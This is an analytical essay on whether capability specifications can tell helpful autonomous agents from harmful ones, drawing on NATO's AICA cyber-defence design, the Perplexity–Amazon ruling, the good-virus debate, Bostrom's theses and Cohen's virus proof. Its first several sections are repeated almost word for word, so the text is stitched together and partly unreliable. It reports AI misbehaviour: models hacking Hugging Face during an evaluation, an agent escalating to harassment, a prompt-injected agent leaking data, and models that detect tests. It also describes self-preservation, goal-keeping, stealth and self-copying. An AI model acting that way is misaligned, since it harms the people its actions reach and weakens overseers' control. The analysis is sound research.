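# Can capability specifications separate helpful from harmful autonomous agents?

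## What a capability specification covers and what it leaves out

A capability specification describes a system by what it can do or how well it does it. Engineers write one before they build the system, buyers use it to compare products, and lawmakers use similar descriptions to define which software a rule covers. An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal through a chain of actions with little human involvement. Specifications for such agents list abilities such as planning, remembering, using tools, persisting (continuing to run after someone restarts the machine or tries to remove the program), hiding, and self-copying.

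Most of these functions are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for legitimate or harmful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, gives the example that systems that write working code also help people write malware. A specification built from such functions may therefore carry no information about purpose, in which case a helpful agent and a harmful one would look alike at the design stage. Whether this is true matters to anyone who drafts rules for agents, because a rule has to depend on something an official can check, and the specification is often the first thing an official sees.

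### The parts of an agent

Definitions of an agent are fairly similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the system perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the consequences, repeating until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names four capacities, which are perception, reasoning, action, and memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent changes its environment by calling external tools or communicating with other agents, and that its memory can include patterns of tool use learned from experience. Combined, these definitions give seven parts if learning and the goal are listed separately.

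Take an imaginary agent that does a household's shopping.

| Part | In the shopping agent | What a specification would normally contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reads the shop's web page | Types of input: screenshots, page text |
| Memory | Keeps past orders and the delivery address | What the agent stores, and for how long |
| Planning | Turns "food for the week" into searches, comparisons and a checkout | Length of task the agent can finish unaided |
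| Tools | A browser, a saved login, a payment card | A list of tools and interfaces |
| Action | Clicks, fills in forms, pays | Permitted operations, speed, error rate |
| Learning | Records which shop keeps running out of milk | Whether the agent updates itself, and how |
| Goal | "Food for the week, under £90" | That the agent accepts instructions in ordinary language |

The right-hand column describes each part of the agent except the goal, in the bottom row, where it describes only an empty slot. Suppose a thief with stolen shop logins buys the same product and tells it to order forty phones for delivery to a rented address. Every entry in the right-hand column would still be true. Each is an intent-neutral requirement, meaning that it names a function but not whom the agent uses it for, whom it uses it against, or whose permission it has. Some agents have no empty slot. The software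 in a thermostat, for example, has its goal built in, and a specification of the thermostat would include it. The problem grows as agents become more general, because the more jobs an agent can take on, the less its designers can write down about the job.

A specification may also cover how much the agent does before it asks the user. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as a design decision separate from capability. It keeps one agent's model, tools and environment fixed and varies only the user's role. The roles run from operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help, to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised, and an agent with many tools can stop for feedback at every step. For the shopping agent, the obvious requirement is that the user press a button before any payment. This protects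 the household from the agent's errors but doesn't stop the thief, who will press the button.

### Capability, disposition, purpose and authorisation

A capability specification normally covers only what an agent can do, such as the household agent completing a checkout. It doesn't normally cover the agent's tendency to pick the cheapest brand, its owner's wish for dinner, or whether the shop has forbidden automated buyers. Arguments about dangerous agents often confuse these facts with one another.

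Capability is what an agent can do, which can be hard to infer from a test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A poor score may mean that the agent lacks the capability or only that the test failed to bring it out. The paper also notes that the same result matters differently in a hospital than in a film-recommendation service.

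Researchers usually call an agent's disposition its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what the subject can do and propensities as what it "*tends* to do". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but may still assign them unfairly if it has a bias about age or gender.

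The two also behave differently in the mathematics. In a standard model from educational testing, the probability that a subject succeeds at a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For dispositions Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

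$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the ends of the band within which the subject does well, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve is hill-shaped, so the subject fails with either too little or too much of the tendency. In the paper's toy case, an agent that likes red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the agent can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. So an engineer can sensibly specify a minimum level of capability, but no single level of caution or sociability suits every task the agent might meet.

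To test the model, the researchers used prompts to push language models from six families up or down on four dispositions: preference for red or blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the fitting, and disposition and capability together predicted better than either did alone. None of the four dispositions amounts to harmfulness, so the experiment does not show that anyone can measure harmfulness. I think the more awkward result for specifications is that prompts could shift the models' dispositions.

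## What a capability specification covers and what it leaves out

A capability specification describes a system by what it can do or how well it performs. Engineers write one before they build the system, buyers use it to compare products, and lawmakers use the same kind of description to limit a rule to certain software. An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal through a chain of actions with little human involvement. Specifications for such agents list abilities such as planning, remembering, using tools, persisting (continuing to run after someone restarts the machine or tries to remove the program), hiding, and self-copying.

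Most of these functions are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, notes that systems that write working code also help people write malware. A specification built from dual-use functions may therefore carry no information about purpose, and a helpful agent and a harmful one may look alike at the design stage. That claim matters to anyone who drafts rules for agents, because a rule has to depend on something an official can check, and the specification is often the first thing the official sees.

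### The parts of an agent

Definitions of an agent are fairly similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the consequences, repeating this loop until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names four capacities, which are perception, reasoning, action, and memory. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an agent also changes its environment by calling external tools or communicating with other agents, and its memory can include patterns of tool use learned from experience. Together, these definitions give seven parts if learning and the goal are listed separately.

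Take an imaginary agent that does a household's shopping.

| Part | In the shopping agent | What a specification would normally contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reads the shop's web page | Types of input: screenshots, page text |
| Memory | Keeps past orders and the delivery address | What the agent stores, and for how long |
| Planning | Turns "food for the week" into searches, comparisons and a checkout | Length of task the agent can finish unaided |
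| Tools | A browser, a saved login, a payment card | A list of tools and interfaces |
| Action | Clicks, fills in forms, pays | Available operations, speed, error rate |
| Learning | Records which shop keeps running out of milk | Whether the agent updates itself, and how |
| Goal | "Food for the week, under £90" | That the agent accepts instructions in ordinary language |

The right-hand column describes the part itself in every row except the bottom one, where it describes an empty slot for the goal. Suppose a thief with a file of stolen shop logins buys the same product and types in an order for forty phones, to go to a rented address. Every entry in the right-hand column stays true. Each is an intent-neutral requirement, meaning that it names a function but not whom the agent serves, whom it acts against, or whose permission it has. Some agents have no empty slot, such as the software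 in a thermostat, which has its goal built in. A specification of the thermostat would include that goal. The problem is worse for agents that can take on more jobs, because their designers can write down less about the job.

A specification may also cover how much the agent does before it asks the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as a design decision separate from capability. It keeps one agent's model, tools and environment fixed and varies only the user's role. The roles range from operator, who plans and asks the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer. For the shopping agent, the obvious version is a button the user must press before any payment. This protects the household from the agent's errors but doesn't stop the thief, who will press the button.

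### Capability, disposition, purpose and authorisation

A capability specification normally covers only what an agent can do. For the household's agent, that means its ability to complete a checkout. The specification leaves out the agent's tendency to pick the cheapest brand, its owner's wish for dinner, and whether the shop has forbidden automated buyers. Arguments about dangerous agents often confuse these facts.

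Capability is what an agent can do, which can be hard to infer from a test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. An agent may score poorly because it lacks the capability, or only because the test failed to elicit it.

An agent's disposition, which researchers usually call propensity, is what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias. It has the skill to find the best allocation, but the bias leads it to choose a worse one.

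The two also behave differently in the mathematics. In a standard model from educational testing, the probability that a subject succeeds at a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For dispositions Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

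$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the ends of the band within which the subject does well, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve is hill-shaped because the subject fails with either too little or too much of the tendency. Their example is an agent that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes the agent choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the agent can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. So an engineer can sensibly write a minimum level of capability into a specification, but no single level of caution or sociability suits every task the agent might meet.

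To test the model, the researchers used prompts to raise or lower four dispositions in language models from six families: preference for red or blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and disposition and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. None of the four dispositions amounts to harmfulness, so the experiment does not show that harmfulness can be measured. Ordinary prompt text changed the dispositions, which is awkward for specifications because the person who deploys an agent can write that text long after the designers have finished.

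The tests for measuring dispositions are also still rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test items for 28 dispositions, including need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote the items and labelled each with the range of the disposition, on a scale from −3 to +3, that should lead to the right answer. Another model judged the range without seeing the label. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

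Purpose is what the owner or user wants from the agent, and it can change while the software stays the same. Whether the law could find a purpose in the agent itself is a separate question. According to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at an appeal hearing in June 2026, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

That hearing concerned authorisation, meaning permission for an agent to act on a given system from the person entitled to give it. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that shops on Amazon through the user's own account. The users wanted ordinary goods and had agreed to this, but Amazon had not agreed and had sent Perplexity cease-and-desist letters. According to the law firm Cooley's note *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, finding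 that the assistant lacked Amazon's authorisation regardless of what its users had permitted.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, so Perplexity never communicates with Amazon directly. The panel therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. It ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to succeed under two anti-hacking statutes. It left contract and tort claims open and warned that a more autonomous agent might fare differently. In September the court let the ruling stand (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). A technical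 description of the assistant would have included the data's route, which mattered a good deal to the ruling, but not Amazon's refusal.

Engineers use "permissions" more narrowly, to mean the actions a deployer has enabled, such as executing code or starting a payment. An agent can have every such permission and still lack authorisation from the owner of the machine it acts on.

### Malicious owners and misaligned agents

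A harmful agent is one that causes serious harm, whether or not anyone meant it to. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) sort cases of harm by the intent of the operator, the person who deploys the agent. A malicious agent is a harmful agent whose owner or user intends the harm. Their examples include a romance-scam agent that keeps up conversations with hundreds of victims, and an espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets.

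Other harmful agents have owners who mean well. Suppose a company tells its customer-retention agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. That agent is misaligned because it pursues ends that its developer and user did not intend. A price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's server with requests because of bad settings is better described as mistaken, since it is doing the intended job badly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment because mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, does much to prevent them.

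Misalignment is harder to anticipate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal, which produced the same behaviour as the right one until the coin was moved.

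In a far larger case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Chocron and colleagues class the incident with misaligned systems. They add that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic. A victim in that position cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether it came from a criminal or an AI laboratory.

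Hijacked agents fit badly into the division between intentional and unintentional harm. For example, a browsing agent may read a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction to send out private data, and follow it. Chocron and colleagues count this as unintentional harm because the operator is benign, although the stranger clearly intended it.

The division matters because a check that works on one kind of harmful agent may be useless on the other. If owners are asked what their agents are for, the owner of a misaligned agent will give an honest and reassuring answer. A swindler's agent may do very well on a test of whether it faithfully does what its owner wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, go further and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment need not do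 so in principle.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Specifications cannot separate helpful agents from harmful ones" could mean any of these:

1. No list of functions separates them.
2. No complete design document separates them.
3. No inspection of the finished system separates them.

The claim about function lists is the easiest to believe. The shopping agent and the thief's agent have the same list, and the requirements in a NATO research group's design for a defensive agent read much like a description of malware.

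A complete design document also contains default instructions, the systems the agent will contact, the points at which it must stop and ask, and the records it keeps. It may include a model specification, which describes how the developer intends a model to behave rather than what the model can do. Even a model specification can leave gaps. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a guide to European rules for general-purpose AI, notes that the principle "Do not assist with the construction of CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) leaves open whether the model may give general factual information about them. Some designs, however, reveal a harmful purpose before the agent runs, such as plans that include a routine for encrypting a stranger's files and a template for the ransom note. The claim about design documents therefore needs a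 separate argument, because identical function lists don't establish it.

An inspector with the finished system can go further by reading its instructions, trying it on tasks and measuring its dispositions. The coin-collecting agent would have passed any inspection that left the coin where it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year before, which weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests. These points suggest that some inspections will fail, but they fall far short of showing that all must. Whether inspection can work may also depend on whether the agent is misaligned, with a fault somewhere in the system, or malicious, with an owner whose plans may not be in the system at all.

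Separating helpful agents from harmful ones is also a stricter standard than shifting the odds that an agent is harmful. A function found in both kinds may still be far more common among the harmful ones, a difference statisticians express as a likelihood ratio.

### Rules that catch too much and too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses things it was meant to cover. One rule can be both. Suppose a legislature tries to prevent fraud by banning any agent that can store a person's password and use it to log in to a shop. The ban covers a household's shopping agent and one that a carer has set up to reorder a patient's supplies. It misses an agent that telephones pensioners and persuades them to transfer their savings, because that agent doesn't need a password. Extending the ban to agents that make phone calls would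 cover the fraudulent agent, but also one that books restaurant tables. Limiting the ban to agents that log in without the account holder's consent would allow the household's agent, but consent is a fact about people, so an official can't determine it from a list of the agent's functions.

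## A defensive agent whose requirements read like malware

Consent matters just as much on a military network, where attackers and defenders may both run software that hides and deletes. In 2016 NATO set up a research group to design an agent to defend such networks. The group's blueprint, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), assumes that enemy malware has already got into the computers of a vehicle or drone. The enemy may be jamming the radio, so remote experts can't help, and the crew has neither the time nor the skill to hunt for the malware. The agent therefore has to find and destroy it mostly on its own.

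*When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) describes abilities that, as far as Théron and Kott knew, no existing agent had. They did not expect the technology to be available for daily military use for another 10 to 15 years. The blueprint is now a historical document, but it is a good test of whether capability specifications reveal purpose, because Théron and Kott were openly on the defending side and had no reason to make their agent look sinister.

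### Taking the sides out

The architecture lists seventeen key requirements. Many contain the words "friendly", "enemy" or "adversary", which identify whose side a machine or program is on. Without those words, most of the requirements describe only functions. The word "malware" also needs to be deleted, because it doesn't name a function. Cobb and Lee (2014), in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason*, quote an official American definition of malicious code that depends on intent and authorisation. It describes software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms an information system.

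One requirement is that the agent detect enemy malware while staying hard for the malware to observe, and then destroy or degrade it. If "enemy malware" is replaced with "other software", an intruder's program that quietly switches off antivirus software would also meet this requirement.

Alessandro Guarino, who later co-authored the architecture, described an advanced attacking agent in *Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Cyber Offence*. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, held by NATO CCD COE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The table compares seven of the architecture's requirements with that agent.

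| Requirement | With the sides removed | Guarino's attacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence and stealth | Stay on the platform without other software noticing | Outlasts known intrusions by anticipating countermeasures |
| Resistance to compromise | Withstand tampering | Withstands counterattacks, especially as a swarm |
| Destructive action | Delete or quarantine software and data unaided | Disrupts or destroys information on the target's computers |
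| Operation without contact | Keep working when cut off from the controller | Attacks for long periods without supervision |
| Planning | Make plans that others will not easily guess | Works out possible routes into a system and picks one |
| Learning | Learn how other software behaves, before and during use | Learns from experience and may revise its goals |
| Self-propagation | Copy itself to another computer | Breaks into the target system, though the paper does not discuss self-copying |

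The match is close in every row but the last, and viruses and worms supply what is missing there. The match arises because two programs fighting over the same computer need many of the same abilities. Enemy malware will try to find and destroy the defensive agent, so the agent must hide. The malware also keeps changing its methods, so the agent must learn.

A list like this can still be evidence. Ordinary antivirus software also stays on a machine and quarantines files, so those functions alone are weak evidence of malware. Stealth combined with self-copying is more suspicious, because few legitimate programs need both. A technician who found such a program on an office computer would have good reason to assume an attack, but would be wrong if it were the NATO agent. Théron and Kott warn that the host's security features will likewise stop or destroy the agent automatically if it isn't compatible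 with them.

### An agent that overwrites its neighbour

An appendix to the architecture, drawn from a journal article by Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Kott, follows an agent called Blue-17 through 28 seconds of imaginary combat. Blue-17 guards one device on a military network, such as an Android phone. When an enemy program, Red-35, gets onto the device, Blue-17 notices suspicious activity and asks its command node for instructions. Blue-17 encrypts the message, splits it into small pieces, disguises them as normal traffic and sends them by different routes. The command node's address keeps changing by a rule that all the agents know, so that Red-35 will have trouble finding the node.

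When no answer comes after three seconds, Blue-17 asks two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23, and after ten it gives up waiting. It isn't confident that Red-35 is hostile, so it diverts the program into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can watch what an intruder does. Then a late reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid digital signature. Blue-17 decides that the enemy has compromised Blue-23, disables it and replaces it with a fresh copy of itself. The timings are only illustrative.

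Real viruses have done much the same. *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (Bontchev, 1994) describes one called Den_Zuko, which removed another virus, Brain, and installed itself in its place. Unlike Den_Zuko, Blue-17 needs the other device's permission. Someone on Blue-17's side has already installed software there that checks a cryptographic credential before allowing the overwriting.

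The scenario also conflicts with one of the architecture's safeguards. The main text allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides, but Blue-17 disables software on a different device. The appendix's separate origin may explain the mismatch. Still, an inspector who had only the document couldn't tell which rule a finished agent would follow.

### Safeguards that survive the deletion

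Even without references to friendly and enemy sides, some provisions still look out of place in a description of malware. The agent must let a human controller observe, direct and modify its actions, and must give the controller data for judging whether it is still trustworthy. It must obey rules of engagement, the orders that say when it may use force. It may copy itself only to friendly machines, and only under exceptional conditions of military necessity.

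The link to a controller is a capability, and attackers want one too. In a 2013 paper, Guarino considers whether an attacking agent should be able to receive new orders from its base, including a command to destroy itself. *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Guarino's position paper for the NATO group's 2017 workshop, discusses offensive and defensive missions together. In it, Guarino expects that, for practical and legal reasons, nobody will deploy either kind of agent without some means of control. Putting a human at the other end is an added duty, but a weak one, because the architecture requires human control only when circumstances permit and, according to its description, remote control will often be impossible. The link works equally well whether or not that human has the right to command the machine, which is a question of authorisation.

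The agent's duty to report on its trustworthiness depends on a technical ability to check for tampering. The architecture suggests a security chip that records a fingerprint of the software when the machine starts, so that others can check whether anyone has altered it. The chip doesn't detect tampering after start-up, so the architecture calls for new techniques that would. Even a perfect check would establish only that the agent is still the one its controller installed. A spy could use the same check to find out whether the other side had captured and altered an implant. The reports would reveal more about the agent's purpose if an outsider could demand them, but the requirement mentions only the controller.

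Rules of engagement are the clearest case of an added duty. The agent needs the capability to compare a proposed deletion with the rules, but commanders supply the rules, and the requirement doesn't contain them. Following rules about targets doesn't prove that an agent's purpose is good, either. Guarino notes that Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, also selected systems by fixed criteria.

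The limit on copying depends most heavily on authorisation. A program can't tell directly whether a machine is friendly, so its engineers have to give it something it can check. Kott and colleagues suggest secret keys that the agents share in advance and hold in hardware, or reputation scores based on how other agents behave, but they still list telling friend from foe as a research challenge. The appendix suggests that several machines might have to approve each copy, and that an agent outside its intended network should remove or destroy itself. A criminal could build all of these functions into a network of hijacked computers to keep rivals out. A valid key shows that a machine is part of the key issuer's network, but not that the issuer had permission to use the machine.

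An inspector can learn more from these provisions than from a list of functions. A criminal has obvious uses for remote control and secret keys, but much less use for rules of engagement that someone else can read and enforce. But anyone can write such provisions into a design document, so the inspector would need to see them working in the finished agent.

### The dispute over good viruses

The idea of a helpful self-copying program is much older than the NATO design and has a poor reputation. Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, recalls Welchia, a worm that exploited a flaw in Windows to patch it. The repair may have been useful, but a worm that enters through a security flaw does so without the owner's permission.

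Bontchev asked members of an online forum on viruses why they disliked such ideas and sorted the answers into twelve objections. Several were that the author can't predict where a virus will go, test it on every system it may reach, or easily recall faulty copies. Another was that antivirus programs would have to admit good viruses while keeping out bad ones, although no general method can even separate all viruses from all other programs. An attacker could also add something harmful to a virus that people had learned to trust. Other objections were that a virus would modify people's data without permission, and that a program that doesn't replicate could do the same job with less risk.

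Kott and colleagues reply that "These criticisms do not apply here." They argue that the agent is not a virus, since it spreads only under explicit conditions and among "authorized and cooperative nodes". They also say that it operates only in military environments, where the concerns don't apply and where any drawback has to be weighed against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent were absent. A year earlier, in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army Networks*, Kott (2018) had claimed only that "most of" the concerns don't apply in military settings.

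The first reason answers the objection about permission, provided that the limits on copying work. Whether it also means that the agent is not a virus depends on the definition of "virus". Bontchev's preferred definition covers any program that replicates by modifying other programs or their environment, whether or not it is malicious or has permission. Bontchev thought the dispute arose mainly because the two sides meant different things by "virus", and proposed conditions that beneficial replication would have to meet rather than rejecting it outright.

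The second reason is weaker. Bugs are no rarer on a battlefield, and an enemy has good reason to capture an agent and modify it. The architecture states that the agent may break a friendly computer or delete important data. Its appendix cites Stuxnet and the Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet, as reasons to worry about spread beyond the intended network. The enemy's threat may justify accepting these risks but doesn't remove them, so Kott's earlier wording, "most of", was more accurate.

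Cobb and Lee, who worked for the antivirus company ESET, applied Bontchev's list to an imaginary government virus that would trace cyberattacks to their source and disable the attacking machines. They saw problems in all twelve areas. Their example is harder to defend than the NATO agent because it would run on other people's computers without permission. But if a bug let the NATO agent copy itself onto a civilian's phone, it would also be running without permission, and its capability specification would not have changed.

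### One definition for attack and defence

Guarino's 2013 paper on attack defines an autonomous agent by six features. The agent belongs to a particular environment, senses and acts on it, pursues a goal, and keeps going over time. It also has an internal model of its environment, with some measure of its preferences, and it can learn, which may change its goals.

Five years later, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on the NATO group's workshop, included a simple agent that Guarino designed with Jana Komárková and James Rowell. They called it a "Hello, World" agent, after the first exercise in many programming courses, and intended it only for defence. The report's definition of an agent has the same six points as Guarino's earlier one, with four repeated word for word and the other two changed by only a few words. Both versions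 say that an agent for warfare "is assigned a target", which suits an attacker better than a defender.

This overlap means less than it may seem to, because Guarino took the first four points from a general definition by the researchers Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, and all six would fit a shopping agent that learns. Guarino called Stuxnet the most advanced cyber weapon then known but concluded that it didn't meet the definition, because it had no map of its network, no continuity of action, no ability to learn and no freedom to choose new targets. A rule against software that met the definition would therefore have banned the defensive agent but not Stuxnet.

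The two designs differ once they get down to particular tasks. The attacking agent looks for weaknesses in a network, writes code to exploit them and plans a way in. The defensive one, AGENTX, manages honeypots on a cloud platform. It can start and stop decoy servers, plant dummy files, quarantine files and call for help from other agents or humans. It learns by trying to increase a reward:

$$R = a\,\frac{H}{S} + b\,\frac{\Delta r}{r} + c\,\frac{J}{W}$$

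H is the number of attacks on the decoys and S the number on the real servers. The available computing resources are r, and Δr is the amount an action frees, which is negative if the action uses resources. J is the number of justified calls for help, W the number of false alarms, and a, b and c are the weights on the terms.

The formula shows what AGENTX is for, since the agent scores well when attackers waste their time on decoys. The design document therefore reveals a purpose that the six-point definition doesn't specify. But the formula doesn't guarantee good behaviour. H/S rises whenever the decoys attract more attacks, so the agent might score well by making the whole platform more tempting to attackers. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the agent's owner has any right to run the platform.

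The prototypes described in the architecture were also narrow. One system, AHEAD, placed decoy tools inside working servers, but its controller was still under development in 2019. Another ran captured malware in a controlled environment and let it steal false passwords, which would lead the thief to a decoy server. Its prototype had only one such plan, for one file-transfer program. Broader abilities came later, from general-purpose language models rather than from the NATO roadmap. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026, unlike AGENTX, were not designed for a single job.

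## Why functions do not determine purpose, and where that argument stops

A general-purpose model gets its job from whoever runs it, often through a written instruction given after the model is built. The general argument that functions don't determine purpose starts from this fact. It also claims that agents with very different goals need much the same functions, and that even an inspector with the complete program has no method that always determines its purpose. These claims have good support, though usually in a narrower form than people assume.

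### A planner with a replaceable goal

In its simplest form, a planner considers the actions open to it, predicts what each would lead to, and picks the one with the best expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and U(s) is the score of that outcome. Most of the engineering goes into predicting outcomes and searching through actions. U defines the goal, and someone can replace it without changing the rest. In the household's shopping agent, U is high when the week's food arrives for under £90, but the thief's copy uses a U that is high when forty phones arrive at the rented address. Agents built on language models rarely contain an explicit U, but the user's instruction serves much the same purpose.

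The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent system could care only about calculating the digits of pi.

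Bostrom argues that a very intelligent agent would not necessarily realise that some goals are wrong and give them up. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support this, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. It might also have other desires that outweigh the moral ones. Bostrom does allow some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might soon lose its intelligence. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis.

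The thesis is about which combinations of goals and abilities are possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also doesn't tell us which goals and abilities tend to occur together in the agents people build. Anyone could own lock picks, for example, but locksmiths and burglars are more likely to own them than most people are. So the thesis rules out deducing an agent's purpose from a list of its abilities, but the list could still be evidence of that purpose.

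### Different goals, the same means

A companion thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why the lists look so similar. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. There are five in the paper:

- staying in existence, since an agent that has been deleted can't finish its task
- keeping its present goals, since an agent with altered goals would stop working towards the original ones
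- improving its own reasoning and knowledge
- getting better technology
- acquiring resources

Several of these match functions that worry people in a specification, such as persistence, resistance to modification, learning, and access to more computing power. The NATO agent needed most of them to defend a vehicle. Even a modest goal can produce them. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check the count again and again, and it has no reason to stop unless some drawback outweighs the tiny benefit of another check.

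The thesis holds only under certain conditions, though. The argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. An agent that converts one spreadsheet and exits gains nothing from surviving a restart, so a persistence function in its specification would be odd and worth asking about. Not every agent gains from more knowledge, either. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent with no easy way to get resources may waste its effort seeking them.

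Convergence is therefore strongest for capable agents with long-running, open-ended jobs. For these agents, the alarming functions are almost useless as signs of bad intent, because they help a hospital's scheduling agent as well as an extortionist's agent. With a narrow agent, an inspector can check what each function contributes to the job, but this requires a statement of the job, which a pure capability specification doesn't contain.

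### Why no detector works on every program

Fred Cohen, who ran some of the earliest experiments with computer viruses, showed in the 1980s that inspecting the program itself, rather than a description of it, isn't enough in general. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as any program that can insert a copy of itself, exact or altered, into other programs. The definition doesn't mention harm. Cohen describes a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space, and attaches itself so that it can unpack the program later. A compiler (software that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program) also meets the definition when it compiles a new version of itself.

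The proof is short. Imagine a perfect detector D, which takes any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. Now someone writes a program, CV, that runs D on CV itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

1. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. It is then not a virus, so D was wrong.
2. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. It is then a virus, so D was wrong again.

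D fails either way, so no perfect detector exists. Cohen extends the result to detectors that watch behaviour, using a compiler as the example. Whether a compiler acts as a virus depends on its input, so a detector would have to judge that input by its appearance, and by the proof above, it can't always do that correctly.

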